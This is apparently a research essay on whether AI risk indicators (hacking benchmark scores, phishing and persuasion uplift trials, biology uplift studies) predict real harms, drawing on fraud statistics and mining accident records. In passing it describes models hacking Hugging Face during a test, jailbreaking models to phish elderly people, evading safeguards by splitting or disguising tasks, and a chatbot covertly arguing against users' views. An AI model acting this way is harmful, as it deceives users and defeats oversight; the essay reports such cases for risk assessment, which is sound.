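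Sceptics also noted that no cyber catastrophe had followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5, which seemed about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI replies that some comparisons of the two models used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and others used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. In any case, a few weeks without a catastrophe are very weak evidence against the warnings, because even people who took them seriously would have expected most such periods to pass without one. Data on whether ordinary attacks increased would better test the link between the indicator and small harms.

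In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into systems at Hugging Face during a test, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that several benchmarks had already shown that models were capable of such an attack. The argument is plausible, but Epoch AI made it after the event. If benchmarks show that many attacks are possible, they will seem to have predicted whichever one happens, unless someone also counts the equally possible attacks that did not happen.

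Reports of attacks gave the indicator little support for most of the summer. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. By early November, the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month, but experts had still not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

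Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The statements quoted in Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, include no figures. The two November reports may both be right, because AI-assisted attacks can increase without a rise in the overall exploitation of software flaws if attackers are mainly changing their tools. The agency may also have learned of some attacks only after the first report.

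The NCSC's account of these attacks is more informative than the rise itself. Attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model carry out the steps of a break-in. Security professionals had built this software to test defences. The attackers combined it with cheap open-weight models or with access bought from illegal resellers, and exploited only familiar weaknesses. The frameworks worked faster and searched more thoroughly than human attackers, and they cost little to run, but they were easy to detect.

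This is close to what Lukošiūtė and Swanda had warned about. It also fits the judgement of Rodriguez and colleagues that AI mainly adds speed and scale, although they were writing about much weaker models. It fits less well with testers' focus on the strongest models and new software flaws. A better indicator for forecasting such attacks might be the cost of finding an ordinary weakness, such as a forgotten password, with a model that anyone can download.

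The scores have kept rising. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The result is a large advance in capability, but it is too recent to compare with later attacks.

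The NCSC has made one checkable forecast, that criminals are "highly likely" to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. But a single such attack would make the forecast correct, and investigators might disagree about what counts as AI-powered.

### Why two rising curves prove little

Someone could plot hacking scores and AI-assisted attacks since 2024 on one chart and find that they rise together. Any two series with a steady trend do that, whether or not one predicts the other. Suppose both rise by a constant amount each quarter for unrelated reasons, with independent random variation around the trend. Their correlation will be roughly

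*V* / (*V* + *σ*²)

where *V* is the variance that comes from the trend and *σ*² is the variance of the random part. If the typical random variation is as large as one quarter's growth, then over eight quarters *V* is 6 and *σ*² is 1, in units of one quarter's growth squared. The correlation is about 0.86, although the two series have nothing to do with each other.

The usual way to remove a shared trend is to compare changes instead of levels. If the indicator works, attacks should rise by more than usual after scores rise by more than usual. But this leaves little data. Eight quarters give seven changes, and with seven pairs of numbers a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5 percent level. If the true correlation were 0.5, which would make the indicator quite useful, a study would need about 29 quarterly changes, or more than seven years of data, for an 80 percent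 chance of detecting it. Few of today's benchmarks would last that long before models solved every task.

More benchmarks would not help much, because they mostly measure the same models. The published estimates also share data: Epoch AI's index includes results from AISI's challenges and simulated networks, and from two benchmarks that Lyptus Research ran. If all three organisations find rapid progress, their findings are therefore not fully independent. If Mythos Preview and the models that followed it represent a single jump in ability, they provide only one observation for testing whether jumps in scores lead to jumps in attacks.

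The rise in attacks that the NCSC saw from September probably wasn't caused by attackers getting open-weight models as capable as Mythos Preview, although the dates fit. AISI estimates that recent open-weight models match the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Counting from April 2026, attackers would have had something like Mythos Preview on their own computers between August and November. But it is easy to find a lag that fits when there is only one jump in capability to match. Attacks on familiar weaknesses don't require Mythos Preview's skill at exploitation, and Epoch AI cautions that the usual lag may not apply to models so far above the trend. Easier-to-use software and cheaper models could have produced the same rise without any jump at the frontier.

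Spending affects the scores as well as the number of flaws that defenders find. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when measuring time horizons, to keep results comparable over time. It allows up to 100 million in its simulated networks and finds that performance would probably still improve beyond that. The right score therefore depends on how much an attacker is willing to pay. If the price of tokens halves, attackers can afford twice as many attempts, even if models and published scores stay the same.

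Safeguards can hide a real relationship between capability scores and harm. Suppose attackers succeed in 20 percent of attempts with an old model that has no safeguards. With a new model they would succeed in 80 percent, but its safeguards block three quarters of attempts before they begin, so attackers still succeed in only 20 percent. The score, measured with safeguards off, has quadrupled, but the harm has not changed. A validation study would need to score models with the safeguards attackers actually face, including what attackers can still achieve by splitting up a task or disguising its purpose.

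### When a warning prevents the harm

A further problem is that risk indicators, unlike weather forecasts, can change the outcome they predict. A developer who believes a warning about a model may restrict access to it, which prevents the predicted attacks. In the invented example below, the test score perfectly predicts the harm a model would do if every attacker could use it.

| Model | Test score | Extra attacks per year with open access | Share of attackers with access | Extra attacks observed |
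|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| B | 40 | 200 | 100% | 200 |
| C | 80 | 400 | 5% | 20 |

The correlation between scores and observed attacks is about −0.6 because the developer restricts only the most dangerous model. A researcher who ignored the access column would conclude that higher scores go with fewer attacks.

Mythos Preview resembles model C. In April, Anthropic considered it too dangerous for a general release and gave it to defenders first. Epoch AI thinks that models of this strength have so far probably helped cybersecurity more than they have harmed it, largely because of such restrictions. The quiet summer that followed could mean that the warning was right and the restrictions worked, or that the warning was exaggerated.

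If people attribute every year without the predicted attacks to precautions, no outcome can count against the indicator, and the main argument for testing it on small harms disappears. Developers could avoid this by making a conditional forecast when they restrict a model. For example, a developer might predict that attacks through newly disclosed software flaws will double within six months of the release of the first open-weight model with the same score. The forecast would remain untested until that release, and would fail if attacks did not then double in that time.

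Even then, the precautions will have changed the risk being forecast. By the time attackers obtain an equivalent model, defenders may have fixed thousands of the flaws it could have exploited. To account for this, researchers could make separate forecasts for organisations that install security updates quickly and those that don't. Attacks should rise mainly among the slow organisations if the warning was right and patching worked, but should rise little in either group if the warning was exaggerated. Because the groups also differ in other ways, researchers should compare the change in attacks on each group rather than the number.

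### Open-weight releases and staggered access

Researchers could learn more from natural experiments, in which an event changes attackers' access to AI for reasons unrelated to the number of attacks. The end of the free domain programme in 2023 was a similar experiment for phishing. It suddenly changed one known input, the supply of free domains, while an organisation was already counting the outcome. Researchers learned more from it about what limits phishing than from several years of rising language-model scores.

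The release of a strong open-weight model is the closest equivalent for hacking. The developer cannot later withdraw the model, and users can remove its safeguards, so precautions distort the comparison much less. Testers can also score such models soon after they appear. In July 2026, for example, AISI and its American counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), on an open-weight Chinese model.

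A researcher would compare attacks that the new model makes easier with attacks that it doesn't affect. Suppose a model is much better than its predecessors at exploiting flaws in websites but no better at using stolen passwords. Before the release there are 200 website intrusions and 300 password intrusions a month. Six months later there are 280 website intrusions and 330 password intrusions a month. Password intrusions have risen by 10 percent, so without the new model we would expect website intrusions to have risen by 10 percent too, to about 220. The actual number is 60 higher, or 27 percent, which is an estimate of the model's effect. The estimate could still be wrong if something else affected only websites, such as the discovery of a serious flaw in popular web software in the same month.

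Comparing intrusions before and after a release also requires a lot of data. With 100 independent intrusions a week, a comparison of the 12 weeks before a release with the 12 weeks after it would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of about 11 percent. But attackers usually hit several victims in one campaign, so intrusions are not independent. If each campaign has five victims, the change would have to be about 26 percent for the comparison to have the same chance of detecting it.

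The greater difficulty is that an open-weight release may change attacks less than the model's score suggests. Attackers who buy access from illegal resellers could have used a closed model of the same strength months earlier, and others may need months to build the new model into their tools. If a stronger open-weight model appears every three months and attackers take six months to adopt each one, the effects of successive releases overlap. The best releases to study would be those far more capable than earlier open-weight models, and there will be few of them. A small effect after an ordinary release would be weak evidence against the indicator.

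Staggered access to a new model would allow a cleaner comparison, though mainly for defensive use. Anthropic chose which organisations received Mythos Preview first, and Epoch AI's 21 organisations are prominent companies and projects that would probably have found more flaws than average anyway. A developer with more applicants than places could instead admit them in random order and give those still waiting the same budget to spend on older models. If the first group found many more serious flaws, spending could not explain the difference, and the experiment would show that the newer model's higher evaluation score corresponds to greater ability on real software.

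The same lottery could in principle show whether early access prevents break-ins. If 10 percent of organisations normally suffer a break-in each year and early access halves that, a developer would need about 430 organisations in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Developers may also reasonably refuse to use a lottery for organisations that run hospitals or power grids. They could admit those first and randomise the order only for the rest.

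## Whether uplift studies have tracked fraud, influence campaigns and biological misuse

Unlike hacking scores and attack counts, uplift studies can show that AI caused a difference between groups, because researchers can decide at random who gets to use it. But that difference is a useful risk indicator only if larger effects in trials go with more harm outside them. How well anyone can test this link from indicator to small harm depends on how much harm there is to compare with. Fraud victims file hundreds of thousands of complaints a year. Influence campaigns are often visible, but their effects mostly aren't, and biological attacks are very rare.

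### Trials of AI-written phishing

Spear phishing is phishing tailored to its recipient, which used to take a skilled person's time. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested whether AI could do it alone. They recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups. Twelve percent of recipients clicked on a link in an ordinary scam email, compared with 54 percent for emails written by human experts, 54 percent for emails from a fully automated AI system, and 56 percent for AI emails with some human help.

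Each group had only about 25 people, so although the AI and human experts had equal click rates, their true rates could differ by nearly 30 percentage points in either direction. The comparison also favoured the AI, which researched each recipient separately, while the experts wrote one email for their whole group. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is a journal version that reports the same click rates, so it shouldn't count as a second trial.

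A much larger trial found AI clearly worse than a human at phishing. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent phishing emails to more than 7,700 employees of a German university as part of its security training. Their software searched the web for each email address, and AI models summarised the results and wrote an email tailored to them.

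| Type of email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | about 10% |
| Personalised by a human | 99 | 24 | 24% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate. This probably overstates the gain, because they could personalise emails only for staff who had some public information about them, and most of the generic emails went to staff who had none. Staff with public information clicked on generic emails about 6 percent of the time, averaged over the published subgroups, and personalisation raised that rate by a factor of about 1.7.

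Other features of the trial probably made AI look weaker than it is. The university had told staff that a phishing exercise was coming, and the AI models were small enough to run on a single graphics card. Staff with the most public information about them clicked least on the AI's emails (6 percent, against 12 or 13 percent for the others), apparently because the models wrote vaguer messages when given long profiles. A stronger model might not have had this problem.

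The AI's emails drew less than half as many clicks per email as those written by the researcher, who spent seven minutes on each. But the AI's clicks cost far less. An AI email cost about 3 cents, or about 30 cents per click, while the researcher needed about 29 minutes per click, or roughly $14 at an assumed wage of $30 an hour. A criminal targeting a hundred executives might still prefer the researcher, but one who wants to reach everybody at a university would use the AI.

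A click is still several steps away from a loss, and few trials go much further for ethical reasons. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers and deceived 11 percent of them. They didn't test human-written emails, so the result shows that the emails work but not how much AI adds. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) compared AI and human operators in week-long conversations modelled on romance scams. Participants did what the AI asked 46 percent of the time and what the humans asked 18 percent of the time. That is a large difference, but complying with a request in a study doesn't show that someone would send a stranger their savings.

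Some recent studies measure only opinions. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compares people's suspicion of AI-written and real phishing emails, and *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) records whether working people say they would open, investigate, delete or report a message. Such answers are easier to collect than clicks, but they add another step between the indicator and the harm.

### What AI models tell fraudsters

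In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues at AISI (2026) measured how much help a fraudster can get by asking an AI model. They wrote scripts in which someone seeks advice on running a romance scam, impersonating a chief executive or stealing an identity. Each script has 12 prompts, two for each stage from planning to reaching more victims. Law enforcement and policy experts checked the scenarios. The team ran the scripts on 14 AI models, for 20,088 evaluations in total, and had another model grade the responses from 1 to 6 for how directly a criminal could use them.

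The grade was 1 or 2, meaning a refusal or generic information, in 88.5 percent of cases. Only 5.6 percent received a 4 or higher, where 4 means the material is ready to use. The share was 22.5 percent for two models whose safeguards other developers had removed. Requests with a harmless pretext, such as preparing a security presentation, scored 0.86 points higher on average than openly criminal ones. Mai and colleagues conclude that text models gave fraudsters relatively little uplift through information unless the fraudsters made an extensive effort to get around the safeguards.

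As a forecast, this suggests that AI would not increase fraud much, but the overall figures average over all 14 models, and a fraudster needs only one that works. If 22.5 percent of an altered model's responses are ready to use and attempts are independent, four attempts produce at least one such response 64 percent of the time. Mai and colleagues also had no comparison group using ordinary web search, so experts had to judge what a search would have found.

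More importantly, fraudsters may want content from AI rather than information. Organised criminals already know how a romance scam works and use AI to produce the material for it. The FBI describes scammers who use AI to hold thousands of different conversations at once, clone the voice of a relative in distress, and make videos in which celebrities recommend an investment. Mai and colleagues tested only text and note that much of the reported AI fraud involves images and video. A low score on their evaluation could therefore be accurate and still be a poor predictor of fraud.

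### Fraud complaints from 2023 to 2025

Losses reported to the FBI rose by 26 percent in 2025, to $20.9 billion. The complaints that the FBI labels as AI-related do little to explain the rise, because the label means only that the complaint contains a reference to AI. It would cover someone who wrongly suspected a cloned voice, or who lost money in a fake "AI trading" scheme that used no AI. There are also no figures for AI-related complaints from before 2025 to compare with.

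Mai and colleagues cite British fraud figures, but none of them separates cases that involved AI from those that didn't. The figures include a City of London Police estimate that romance fraud cost victims £106 million in a year, and industry figures for identity fraud and the impersonation of executives.

The alternative is to look at all complaints about the types of fraud that AI should make easier. The changes below are calculated from the FBI's totals.

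| Type of complaint | Losses, 2023 | Losses, 2025 | Change in complaints | Change in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | $18.7 million | $215.8 million | −36% | 18 times as high |
| Business email compromise | $2.95 billion | $3.05 billion | +15% | −10% |
| Romance scams | $653 million | $929 million | +30% | +10% |
| Investment fraud | $4.57 billion | $8.65 billion | +84% | +3% |

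Business email compromise depends on convincing messages, so the phishing trials should apply to it particularly well. Yet losses from it rose only 3 percent in two years, which is probably a fall after inflation.

The phishing figures are harder to interpret. In 2024 Heiding and colleagues pointed to a rise in phishing complaints from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023 and expected AI to make the problem worse. Complaints then fell by more than a third, while losses rose more than elevenfold. Some of this must come from how people report phishing and how the FBI records it. Complaints from people aged 60 or over rose from 2,856 to 48,064 while the total fell, and better phishing emails are unlikely to have caused that pattern. The FBI also assigns each complaint to a single type, so a phishing email that led to a fake investment may be counted in the last row of the table.

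Investment fraud fits the trial results best. Losses nearly doubled, almost entirely because the number of complaints rose, as one would expect if AI lets scammers talk to more people. But the FBI attributes much of this fraud to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that use trafficking victims as forced labour, and those organisations could have grown just as fast by adding workers. Overall, the fraud figures neither confirm nor refute the uplift measured in trials.

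### When moving the money is the hard part

In March 2025 a home buyer in Missouri received payment instructions that seemed to come from a title company and sent $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The FBI had the bank freeze the money. A month later, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognised the account from the earlier case and alerted the sending bank, which issued a recall. The fraudsters had deceived the city, but they had no safe account to receive the money.

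One reason a higher click rate need not raise total losses is that a gang may already be stealing as much as its bank accounts can handle. For example, a gang's accounts might be able to move $1 million a month before the banks close them, while its emails already persuade victims to send $1.5 million. If AI doubles the emails' success rate, victims try to send $3 million, but the gang still gets away with only $1 million. Banks freeze the rest, or the gang stops sending emails once its accounts are full. AI saves the gang some work, but victims lose no more than before. If the original emails had brought in only $400,000 a month, the same improvement would have doubled losses to $800,000.

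It is unclear how often fraudsters are at such a limit. In 3,900 cases in 2025, the FBI and banks froze 58 percent of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to steal, so getting the money out is a serious obstacle in at least some frauds. But the frozen money equals only about 3 percent of all reported losses, and the victims in these cases probably noticed quickly.

The limit probably matters less when victims pay in cryptocurrency, which accounted for $7.2 billion of the $8.6 billion lost to investment fraud. That might help explain why investment fraud grew so much faster than business email compromise, where victims usually pay by bank transfer. Companies may also have become better at checking payment requests by phone.

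### Persuasion in trials and in campaigns

AI has become very persuasive in controlled studies. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was better than debate champions at changing people's minds. AI was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations, so it changed people's behaviour as well as their stated opinions.

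Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report an experiment with 3,160 participants in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued about an economic policy moved opinion by the equivalent of 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of using a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view whenever the topic came up moved opinion by about 1 point.

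These results are compatible. In an open debate, the participant is thinking about the policy, and the chatbot can answer one objection after another. People who use a chatbot for recipes and work emails may rarely mention economic policy, and when they do, they probably don't want a debate. A trial of open persuasion holds the audience's attention constant, but attention is often the hardest thing to get outside the trial.

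An influence campaign also has to find an audience. Suppose a campaign targets 10 million voters, 1 percent of them see one of its posts, and 1 percent of those have a long conversation with its chatbot. That leaves 1,000 people. If their opinions move by 21 points on average, the average over all voters moves by 0.002 points. Making the chatbot twice as persuasive would add another 0.002 points, while reaching ten times as many people would add about 0.019.

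Two influence campaigns that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 show that reach can be uneven. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written social media comments seem to have attracted little attention.

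The operators reached people mainly through a staffed office and through editors who accepted articles, and persuasion trials measure neither route. The reports also cover only reach. An official denial shows that a claim circulated, but nobody surveyed readers before and after they saw it to find out whether they believed it. OpenAI can report only the campaigns it detects. Researchers therefore have persuasion scores but almost no outcome data to test whether those scores forecast the effects of influence campaigns.

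Charity fraud might be a better outcome to compare with the donation result, since the task is nearly the same. The FBI began recording it separately only in 2025, when it received 662 complaints and recorded $7.9 million in losses, so any trend will take years to appear.

Whoever controls a popular chatbot would have much less trouble reaching voters. If the chatbot covertly shifted half of all voters by an average of 1 point, the average across all voters would move by half a point, over 200 times as much as in the imaginary campaign. The small effect in the eight-week experiment is therefore reassuring about outsiders who have to attract an audience, but less so about a company or government that already has one.

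### Laboratory trials with no outcomes to predict

Two uplift studies in biology had different results. In one, AI helped non-experts write a protocol for recovering a virus. In the other, a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted the laboratory work itself, AI made no significant difference. The laboratory trial should count for more because it is closer to actual misuse, although a trial of this size can miss a moderate effect.

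Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, offer a standard for judging this. They define uplift as a ratio,

*U* = performance with AI / performance without AI

and recommend that safety studies have at least a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be worrying, for example a *U* of 5. Suppose that 5 percent of novices could complete some piece of laboratory work unaided, and that a trial divides 153 people about equally. It would have roughly a 95 percent chance of detecting a rise to 25 percent, so it would just meet the standard. It would have only about a 20 percent chance of detecting a rise to 10 percent, even though that would double the number of people able to do the work.

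If nobody succeeds without AI, *U* is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that AI has given people a new ability, which calls for the closest scrutiny. With so few successes, an infinite *U* could also easily be due to chance. If three people in the whole trial complete the work and AI makes no difference, all three will be in the AI group about one time in eight.

Such results are nearly impossible to compare with real misuse, because very few people try to make a biological weapon and those who do hide it. A failed attempt to grow a virus leaves no victim to report it, and if police do uncover a plot, the government may keep the details secret. Biological misuse also provides few cases of intermediate harm to study, because an attempt that succeeds could already be a catastrophe. Even a complete record of failed attempts might contain too few cases to show whether AI had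 raised the success rate.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing harmless substitute tasks against one another. Researchers would rely on a substitute only if performance on it predicts performance on similar tasks well enough, for example by explaining more than a quarter of the variation in new data. That would improve on choosing tasks by intuition. It would show whether laboratory skill carries over between tasks, but not whether anyone with that skill intends to cause harm.

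### Attempts, success and loss

Risk modellers estimate yearly harm as *N* × *p* × *L*, where *N* is the number of attempts, *p* is the probability that an attempt succeeds and *L* is the average loss per success. An uplift study estimates how much AI changes *p* and holds *N* and *L* fixed by design. Outside the study, criminals choose *N* and often change their targets, which changes *L*, while defenders try to lower all three.

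In the invented example below, criminals send phishing emails, and an attempt succeeds if the recipient makes a payment.

| Situation | Attempts | Success per attempt | Loss per success | Total loss | Uplift in a trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 million | 0.1% | $5,000 | $5 million | – |
| AI makes emails more convincing | 1 million | 0.3% | $5,000 | $15 million | 3 |
| The same, but banks recover most of the money | 1 million | 0.3% | $1,500 | $4.5 million | 3 |
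| The same emails, but criminals switch to companies | 100,000 | 0.3% | $100,000 | $30 million | 3 |
| AI makes emails cheaper but no more convincing | 10 million | 0.1% | $5,000 | $50 million | 1 |

With an uplift of 3, losses could do anything from falling slightly to rising sixfold. The largest increase is in the last row, where there would be no uplift to measure in a trial. The German university trial suggests this could happen in practice. AI did worse than a human per email but was about fifty times cheaper per click, so its main effect on crime might be through *N*, which was not measured.

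The factors also influence one another. If phishing becomes more profitable, more criminals take it up, and employers respond with training and stricter payment rules. At the German university, phishing exercises in 2024 had click rates of 5 to 7 percent, compared with about 4 percent for generic emails in the later trial. Czybik and colleagues think staff may have learned to recognise phishing emails, although holidays and inactive accounts could also explain the drop.

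An uplift study can still be a good indicator of the one factor it measures, success per attempt. To check whether it is, researchers would have to measure that factor outside the trial instead of total losses. Large employers and email providers could do this for phishing, since they can record how many malicious messages arrive and how many recipients click. Suppose a trial finds that AI triples success per attempt, and losses at a group of companies then rise sixfold. If the companies' records show twice as many attempts and twice the loss per success, success per attempt has risen by only half, so the trial overestimated the effect of AI despite the large rise in losses. Complaints to the FBI can't be used for this check, because they don't show how many emails people ignored.

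## What accident records show about minor and major events

Mines, refineries and nuclear plants, unlike AI, have long records of both minor accidents and disasters, so they offer a way to examine the link between small harms and catastrophe. Safety researchers have argued since the 1930s about whether minor accidents predict major ones. This is a debate about the severity ladder assumption in another setting.

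### Heinrich's and Bird's ratios

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, published a ratio based on tens of thousands of accident reports. For each major injury he counted 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injured nobody. In 1966 Frank Bird used 1.7 million reports from almost 300 companies and found 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents that damaged property and 600 near misses for each serious injury. Safety managers usually draw these figures as a triangle, and many concluded that reducing minor accidents would reduce serious ones in proportion.

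That conclusion combines the claim that the ratio of minor to major accidents is stable with the claim that both have the same causes. Either can be true without the other. Suppose that each decade forklifts kill one worker at a factory, while lifting boxes causes 300 sprains. The ratio stays at 300 to 1 while the work stays the same, but preventing every sprain would not save the worker. If forklift crashes caused the sprains too, the minor and major accidents would share a cause, but fitting seat belts that made crashes less deadly would change the ratio.

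The claim of a stable ratio has held up badly. Heinrich's files are lost, so nobody can check his count. A British study from the mid-1990s found 207 major and 2,754 minor injuries for each death, while a 1991 study of work in confined spaces found only 1.2 minor injuries for each serious or fatal one. A defender of Heinrich quoted in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* says the numbers were never meant as statistical data. If so, the ratio can't be relied on, but minor and major accidents could still share causes, and that claim matters more for AI.

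### Injuries and deaths in American mines

The best test comes from mining, because American mines have to report injuries and certain dangerous events to the government. In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) followed 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012 to see whether a mine with more incidents in one year was more likely to have a death in the next. Mines had at least one death in a year in 668 cases, or roughly one mine-year in 300, judging by how long the mines stayed active.

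Their basic model is a logistic regression, in which *P* is the probability of a death in the following year:

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × number of incidents

The quantity e^*b*₁ is the odds ratio, the factor by which each additional incident multiplies the odds of a death. Because deaths are rare, odds and probabilities are almost the same. Yorio and Moore first fitted the model with each type of incident on its own, then with all four types together and the number of hours worked at the mine.

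| Incident in the previous year | Total, 2000–2012 | Odds ratio, alone | Odds ratio, all types and hours together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Near miss | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Every type of incident predicts deaths when entered alone. But large mines have more incidents of every type and more deaths, and much of the relationship disappears in the last column. Hours worked are also a strong predictor. In the combined model, a mine with ten times the hours has about six times the odds of a death. The same problem would arise in AI data, where widely used models will be involved in more incidents of every kind.

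The order of the odds ratios only partly fits a triangle. Disabling injuries are the strongest predictor of deaths and near misses the weakest, but injuries with lost days predict deaths less well than milder injuries do. Yorio and Moore calculate that about 83 near misses have the same effect as one disabling injury. This seems to be a mistake, because odds ratios multiply. Since 1.08 raised to the 25th power is about 6.8, roughly 25 near misses are enough.

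Near misses look more useful when one compares rates. Mines that had a death the following year had about twice as many lost-day injuries per hour worked as other mines, but nearly seven times as many near misses. The near misses in this data are serious events that mines must report by law, such as roof falls, unplanned explosions and hoisting equipment failures. About three quarters were falls of rock from a roof or working face, which Yorio and Moore point out could easily have killed someone.

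However, a reported roof fall may partly just identify a mine as underground, where work may be more dangerous for many reasons. Roof falls happen only in underground mines, and nearly half of the mines in the sample were sand and gravel operations. The models adjusted for hours but not for the type of mine.

### How the definition of severity changes the result

Yorio and Moore then measured severity by the number of days injured miners were off work or on restricted duties. They compared each group of mines with mines that had no such days.

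| Lost or restricted days in the previous year | Odds ratio, unadjusted | Odds ratio, adjusted for hours |
|---|---|---|
| Total of 1–16 | 2.55 | 0.95 (not significant) |
| Total of 17–100 | 6.30 | 1.75 |
| Total above 100 | 17.34 | 2.69 |
| Average of 1–3 per incident | 1.12 (not significant) | 0.86 (not significant) |
| Average of 4–10 per incident | 2.22 | 1.26 (not significant) |
| Average above 10 per incident | 3.20 | 1.64 |

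The triangle appears when sites are grouped by total days lost to injury, with the odds of a later death rising at every step. The pattern looks more regular than it should, because Yorio and Moore tried various groupings and reported ones within which the effect was fairly stable. The total also mixes the severity of injuries with their number. The average per incident separates the two better, and after adjustment only an average above ten days is clearly associated with later deaths. Mild injuries therefore seem to add little or nothing to the forecast.

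Data on the same mines and deaths can support or undermine the triangle, depending on how researchers group the minor events. Researchers using AI-assisted attacks to validate an AI indicator would have even more freedom, since they could rank attacks by money lost, systems entered or hours of disruption, which is another reason to set the rules in advance.

Yorio and Moore conclude that no fixed ratio exists between minor incidents and deaths, but that reducing minor incidents should reduce deaths by some unknown proportion. Their data better support using minor incidents to predict deaths than reducing them to prevent deaths. Bad management may cause both the injuries and the deaths at a mine, so preventing the injuries without improving the management might not prevent any deaths. Yorio and Moore acknowledge that mines may not report every incident and that they did not analyse whether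 minor and fatal accidents had the same causes.

Even a good predictor removed little of the uncertainty. Tripling a risk of one in 300 gives one in 100, so 99 out of 100 mines with that warning would still have no death the following year. The warning is useful for deciding where to send inspectors, but people could easily mistake it for a false alarm.

### A second period with different predictors

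Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020), in *Lagging or leading?*, repeated the exercise with 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017. The data included 413 mine-years with at least one death. They adjusted for hours worked and entered each type of incident separately. The odds of a death in the next year rose by 2 percent for each lost-day injury, 4 percent for each other reportable injury and 3 percent for each near miss. These effects compound, so 20 additional lost-day injuries would raise the odds by about half.

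Disabling injuries, the strongest predictor in the earlier study, were not significant in the later one, while the two milder kinds of injury were. The milder injuries may have become significant because they were no longer tested in the same model as the other types. That change should have favored disabling injuries too, so it can't explain why they lost significance. Disabling injuries are rare, so chance is a plausible reason. Near misses were the only type of event that predicted deaths in every version of both studies, but the studies share seven years of data, so they don't confirm this result independently.

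Yorio and colleagues also found that reports of near misses rose by 67 percent in the year after a death. They think miners became more willing to report. If so, the count of minor events partly reflects how worried people are, as do counts of AI-assisted attacks after a well-publicised model release.

In some other industries, fewer reported minor events have gone with more deaths. Yorio and colleagues cite research in construction in which efforts to reduce already low injury numbers to zero were followed by a greater likelihood of deaths. In commercial aviation, more reported incidents went with fewer deaths, and most US states with high workplace death rates had low rates of non-fatal injury. One explanation is that pressure to show good numbers leads people to hide incidents, so a low count can mean that dangers are building up unnoticed.

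None of the mining results is about disasters. Both studies recorded only whether a mine had a death in a given year, so the 2010 Upper Big Branch explosion, which killed 29 miners, counts the same as an accident that killed one. About 87 percent of the fatal events from 2000 to 2012 killed one person. The studies therefore show that minor injuries carry some information about individual deaths, which are far smaller in scale than a catastrophe.

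### Prediction without shared causes

*Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) presents the results for 2000 to 2012 again for readers in the mining industry. It uses the same data, so it isn't a replication, but it adds a breakdown of causes. The table covers six of these causes and gives the share of each type of incident that came from each one.

| Cause | Deaths | Disabling injuries | Lost-day injuries | Near misses |
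|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered haulage, such as trucks and conveyors | 29% | 15% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Machinery | 19% | 24% | 11% | under 0.3% |
| Slip or fall | 10% | 3% | 25% | under 0.3% |
| Dust explosion | 9% | under 0.3% | under 1% | 4% |
| Roof fall | 9% | 2% | 3% | 73% |
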